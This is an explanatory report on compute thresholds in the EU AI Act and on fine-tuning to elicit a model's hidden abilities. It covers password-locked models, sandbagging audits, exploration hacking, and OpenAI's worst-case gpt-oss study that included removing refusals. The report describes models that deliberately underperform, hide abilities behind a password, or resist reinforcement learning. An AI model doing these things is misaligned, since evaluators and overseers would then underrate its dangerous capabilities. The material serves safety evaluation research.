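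Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone other than the original developer who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. They then have to document only the modification and its training data, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that further training by the original developer never creates a new model, however much compute it takes.

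An outsider often can't know how much compute the original took. As Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains, the guidelines then provide substitute thresholds. These are a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. At PostTrainBench's upper price of $3 an hour for an H100, the thresholds work out as follows:

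| Case | Operations | H100-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One PostTrainBench run | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 10 | $30 |
| Unknown compute, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 23,000 | $70,000 |
| A third of Qwen3-4B's pretraining | 2.9 × 10²³ | 200,000 | $600,000 |
| Unknown compute, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 million | $7 million |

Very little fine-tuning comes near these amounts. Even the reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek's base model into R1-Zero, and greatly improved its maths, took only about a ninth of the compute that the rule requires. An outside company that did the same training would therefore have been well below the threshold.

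The Commission deliberately set the threshold high so that the many companies that adapt models for their own use would not take on a provider's obligations. That is reasonable for most of the fine-tuning in PostTrainBench, which mainly taught small models to answer in the right format. But the threshold is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. Training only thirteen parameters can raise a maths score, and a few dozen solutions from a stronger model can help a model solve problems it had failed hundreds of times. Slaughter and May describes the underlying test as whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, with the one-third rule as an indicator. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the Commission says it will still assess individual cases, so it has some room to consider other evidence.

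Fine-tuning also weakens the 10²⁵ threshold. If it has a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on some dangerous task, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations can, once fine-tuned, perform that task as well as an unmodified one trained with 10²⁵. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* argues that the threshold made more sense when the Act was drafted, because pretraining then accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute. Developers now also use compute for synthetic data, training on a stronger model's outputs, and reinforcement learning for reasoning, and regulators often don't count it.

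Better algorithms also make the threshold less effective. With a sixfold improvement each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations now could be matched with 10²⁵ in about fifteen months. Many of the Claude models in Kaplan's statement may still be above the European threshold, since "less than 10²⁶" could mean 5 × 10²⁵. But most would have fallen below the 10²⁶ threshold in the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force. backslashN draws a similar conclusion about proposed international agreements. Some would let developers publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors can monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them, but that assumption fails if much smaller clusters are enough.

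The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology makes that necessary, and lets it designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if the model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Such a designation depends on measuring those capabilities, which takes more work than counting operations and can miss an ability that appears only after fine-tuning.

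OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies base voluntary limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a base model predicts text. Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss would automatically account for better pretraining algorithms. However, as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a model that learns to solve far more problems through reinforcement learning still has the same pretraining loss.

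## Fine-tuning to find the most a model can do

Safety evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities before its developer decides whether to release it and what safeguards it needs. The model's default score can badly mislead them because users may later get much more out of it. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the model scored zero on a set of long-answer questions about biological risks because it declined to answer them. A copy they had fine-tuned for capability beat the human expert baseline of about 20 percent.

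Evaluators need the highest score that anyone could plausibly reach with the model. If the weights are public, that includes scores reached by fine-tuning, and the developer can't take the weights back. Any score the evaluators measure is only a lower bound, and for an ordinary model nobody knows the maximum to compare it with.

### Abilities behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this problem by building models with a known hidden ability. They trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. If x is a question, the training set contained two sorts of pair:

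(x, a weak answer to x) and (password + x + password, a strong answer to x).

The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the weak examples had a different sentence in its place, so the model had to learn the specific password rather than respond to any added sentence. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and the test measures how much of that score a method can recover without the password.

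The experiments covered programming problems, competition maths, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The locked models had about 7 billion parameters. The weak answers came from Pythia-1B, a much smaller and older model, for every task except MMLU.

On the three tasks with long answers, training many times on a single good example was often enough to restore most of the hidden ability, and 512 examples were not much better than four. On MMLU, this took a few hundred examples.

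The lock hides little more than a choice between strong and weak answers, so reversing it takes very little information, a pattern associated with elicitation when measured by excess description length. A long, correct program is far more likely to come from the strong model than from Pythia, so one example is almost enough to identify the source. A correct multiple-choice answer is much weaker evidence. If strong answers are right 60 percent of the time and weak ones 25 percent, each correct answer multiplies the odds that the strong model is the source by 2.4, and ten multiply them by about 6,300. A few dozen examples should therefore be plenty. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest another reason why MMLU needed more: short answers are easy to memorise. A model can then fit the examples without changing how it answers new questions.

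### When examples of one task unlock another

Evaluators may have good examples for only part of what they want to test. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained on 512 examples from one part of a task and tested the model on the rest. Training on one area of maths fully restored performance in the others. When they had locked a model on both maths and programming, training on one also restored performance in the other. This usually worked even if each area had its own password, though those models were less securely locked to begin with. On MMLU, the results varied by subject.

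A later experiment, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), shows when this kind of transfer can fail. One team built five models, some of which sandbagged (deliberately did worse than they could), and another team tried to identify which ones. A model called Cedar hid its ability on many tasks, and training it on one solved science question raised its score on a set of computer security challenges by 17 points. Another model, Oak, hid its ability only on the security challenges. Training it on a solved reasoning problem raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not improve its score on the challenges. Training on a task where a model isn't hiding its ability probably does little to stop it hiding ability on other tasks. Evaluators who lack a good example of the dangerous task itself therefore can't rely on examples of a safer one.

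The experiment also shows that a model can score higher than it does with the password. Training on a single example of the tested task always raised Cedar above its password score. On the security challenges, it raised Oak's score by about 35 points, compared with 13 for the password. Taylor and colleagues chose the best point in training by its score on the test itself, which exaggerates the gain somewhat, but the example probably also taught the model something or improved the format of its answers. Models that weren't sandbagging gained up to 10 points on some ordinary tests, so a rise after fine-tuning is poor evidence of sandbagging. Even with fine-tuning, the second team judged only two of the five models correctly.

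### Weak examples and rewards

Fine-tuning worked less well when the examples were poor. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from Llama 7B, which performs better than Pythia but below the locked models' hidden ability. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often scored far below what they did with the password, and adding more examples didn't close the gap. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their result makes such a test less conclusive.

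Fine-tuning on correct examples could also fall short. When the task was to explain mistakes in programs, training on high-quality reference answers left a large performance gap, while training on answers from the strong version of the same model nearly closed it. It may be hard to train a model to imitate answers that are very different from its own.

RL can still work without good examples if evaluators can recognise a good answer. In the simplest successful method, the model wrote 640 answers, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and explaining mistakes. It worked less well in maths, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B and so produced very few correct answers to reinforce. It failed when the locked model produced random tokens. Training first on a few mediocre examples often got RL to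 a high score in fewer steps.

A model could also make RL fail by avoiding good answers. Jang, Falck and colleagues trained reasoning models to do this in *Exploration Hacking* (2026). RL could not restore the ability of the most strongly trained models, but SFT on good examples could.

### Is a locked ability like an unused one?

A locked model, like an ordinary model with an unused ability, has a capability in its weights that its default score doesn't show. But there are several reasons to expect a locked ability to be easier to bring out.

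Fine-tuning adds the lock at the end of training, and changes made that late are often superficial. To test whether this makes the lock easier to remove, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models on a toy task of applying simple functions to a row of numbers. Some models learned the task before they were locked, while others were locked from the start of training. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but still not many. This is reassuring, although the models had only 18 million parameters.

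The locked ability had also been trained recently, on strong answers to exactly these questions, whereas an unused ability may consist of pieces of knowledge that the model has never combined. Locked models at least attempt the task, which gives RL some successes to build on, but a model that has never attempted a task may have none.

A method that fails on password-locked models is probably too weak to trust, but success on them is only moderate evidence that the method would find an unused ability. Greenblatt and colleagues consider their results less informative about accidental failures to show an ability than about deliberate ones.

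The test also leaves out anything that fine-tuning could teach. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt is reasonable only if it doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, it can ask the model to translate like a professional but can't include a French–English dictionary. That definition suits a model that people can only prompt, but if they have the weights, the evaluator also has to consider what they could teach the model.

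### Examples that damage the model

Good examples often have to come from another model, and training on them can damage the trained model's other abilities, as it did in Karan and colleagues' chemistry experiment. In *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, Prasanna, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained several models on other models' replies to ordinary chat requests. The trained models mostly kept their scores on MMLU and on following instructions, but some did much worse on MATH-500 and olympiad problems, which need long reasoning. Qwen models got worse even when the replies came from the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

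Prasanna and colleagues tentatively conclude that the student picks up a style of reasoning that it doesn't use well. Their best evidence is that a small amount of training on the student's own earlier replies, to requests unrelated to the tests, usually restored most of its performance. Training on lists of numbers written by another model also did much less harm than training on chat replies, although the numbers were harder for the student to predict.

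De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found a similar effect with the content more closely controlled. They had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-4B rewrite the same set of answers, then trained Qwen3.5-4B on each version. Training on GPT-4.1's version lowered its GPQA score more. Rewrites by the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 also lowered the score, while rewrites by a larger Qwen model did about as little harm as Qwen3.5-4B's own. A teacher's similarity to the student seems to matter more than its strength.

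An evaluator who trains a model on another model's solutions may underestimate the model's maximum performance, especially on tasks that require long reasoning. Greenblatt and colleagues got good results with examples from GPT-4, but their locked models had not been trained to reason at length.

There are several ways to limit the damage:

- **Mix in the student's own replies.** De la Fuente and Conmy found that this preserved most of the GPQA score and kept the behaviour they were training. When they added the student's replies only afterwards, the score recovered but the behaviour faded. In a model that hides an ability, that order might bring the hiding back.
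- **Use a smaller learning rate.** Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that this greatly reduced the general damage from specialised training.
- **Use RL where possible.** Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, in *RL's Razor*, found that RL preserved earlier abilities better than SFT for similar performance on the new task.

It makes sense to try several methods and keep the highest score, after confirming it on new questions.

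Newer studies still use SFT as the baseline for comparison. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted approach and a strong one. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tests a method that changes a model's internal activations but not its weights. On multiple-choice questions, this method matched fine-tuning for eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It also restored hidden programming ability, but only in three models that specialised in code. If two such different methods gave the same maximum, that measurement would be more believable.

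### OpenAI's worst-case study

Unlike a password-locked model, gpt-oss had no known maximum. Wallace and colleagues wanted to find out how dangerous it could become if a skilled attacker fine-tuned it. They assumed the attacker had strong technical knowledge, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They played the attacker themselves, mainly using RL with OpenAI's own training system.

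The researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, a stronger model whose weights are not public, and with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its Preparedness Framework at which a model would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it should be below that level too.

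In biology, it came close to o3:

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 1 point higher | about level with Kimi K2 | above a strong individual, below the group's consensus |
| Correcting published lab protocols | lower | slightly above DeepSeek | below |
| Correcting unpublished lab protocols | lower | clearly higher | below |
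| Long answers on biological risk | lower | about level with all three | above |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit | similar on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek | not compared overall |

The one-point lead over o3 is too small to mean much. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which used the final release instead of a slightly earlier version, puts o3 first on that test.

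Fine-tuning added very little in cybersecurity. The main test was a set of professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find hidden text. The score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On five longer exercises in simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints.

### What each technique added

| Technique | Biology | Cybersecurity |
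|---|---|---|
| Getting the model to stop declining | a main source of the gain | nothing, since it never declined |
| Web browsing | a main source of the gain | useful in 4 percent of attempts |
| RL on tasks from the field | still below experts at correcting protocols | slight rise, possibly chance |
| SFT on a stronger model's successes | not reported | no improvement |
| Choosing the best of several next steps | not reported | at most 4 points |
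| More attempts | no gain from majority voting | slow gains |

Part of the rise in biology scores therefore came from answers the model could already have given, and part from information it could look up. The increase from zero on the long-answer test is weak evidence of how much biology the model learned.

Wallace and colleagues think cybersecurity improved so little because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to work with tools. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses rather than anything specific to security. It misjudged how long commands would take, used tools incorrectly or gave up on promising approaches. Training on security challenges did little to correct these weaknesses.

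The SFT result is less conclusive. The examples came from a predecessor of o3, so they may have had the problem that Prasanna and colleagues later described. Wallace and colleagues tried to avoid a mismatch by having gpt-oss reword the examples, but that didn't help either.

To estimate the effect of more attempts, they fitted the usual pass@k formula with an added exponent, α,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

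where p is the chance of success in one attempt and α is 1 if attempts are independent. If the model tends to repeat its mistakes, α is smaller and extra attempts add less. Suppose p is 10 percent. Independent attempts would reach a 75 percent chance of success after about 13 tries, but with α = 0.5 it would take 13.2², or about 173. For the professional challenges, the fitted curve reached 75 percent at 367 attempts. Wallace and colleagues call this a naive estimate. They consider that many attempts feasible for a well-funded group working offline, but a deterrent for anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

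Wallace and colleagues didn't estimate where their RL runs would plateau or check how well their training recovers an ability the model is known to have. They could have suppressed a harmless skill in a copy of gpt-oss and tried to restore it with the same training. Restoring it would have made the low cybersecurity scores more convincing.

### METR's review

Before the release, OpenAI asked outside experts to review the method. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. It could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. It also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of its published account. METR says it didn't change its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but removed a comparison with an earlier draft of the study.

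Several recommendations concerned the test on published lab protocols. It was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so METR thought it might determine whether a model counted as High. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance. OpenAI corrected it, reran all the models and added more relevant training data. It also separated refusals from failures caused by lack of ability, and published more about how scores changed with extra attempts.

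METR considers five of its six urgent requests met. Its remaining criticism is that OpenAI has not published clear criteria for rating a model as High, such as which expert scores the model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. It later said that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or the reasons for them.

The margin in biology was small. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold, and OpenAI had treated another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology in July 2025. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss was about as capable as o3, even a modest underestimate of its maximum capability could change its rating. Outsiders don't know the thresholds, so they can't tell how large an underestimate that would take.

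OpenAI also turned down some of the reviewers' suggestions, including letting the model choose the best of several attempts throughout the tests. OpenAI had tried something similar in cybersecurity and expected little further gain. That expectation is reasonable for cybersecurity, but the earlier trial is weaker evidence about open-ended biology questions, where majority voting isn't possible and choosing the best answer might work better.

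### How long the result holds

The study's scores are a minimum for what people can now do with gpt-oss. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that the cybersecurity results are probably lower bounds, because better tools or training could raise them substantially. Wallace and colleagues add that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that further pretraining might help more than RL on tasks that depend on knowledge. But further pretraining may not bring easy gains, since the pretraining data for OpenAI's o4-mini contained about twice as much biology as that for gpt-oss, and the two models did about equally well on biology tests.

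The cybersecurity result seems the most likely to become outdated. Better software around a model can reduce poor time management and clumsy tool use without changing the model's weights. Training methods are also improving. In PostTrainBench, the score that the same small models reached in ten hours more than doubled as the agents training them became more skilled. Stronger teachers are available too, but training on another model's examples can harm a student, so a stronger teacher won't always produce a stronger student.

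More money could also change the result. At $3 an hour, a million dollars buys about 330,000 hours on an H100 GPU, or 16 percent of the 2.1 million hours that OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues don't say how much computing their runs took. METR notes that its review did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or cases where one group does the expensive work for others. For example, a biology company might retrain the model heavily for legitimate research and publish the new weights.

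OpenAI's other conclusion, that gpt-oss added little to what open models could already do, is better supported. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools, so the comparison probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead. Any stronger open models released since would make its contribution even smaller. But they warn against relying on this comparison alone, because a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level without any one appearing to add much.
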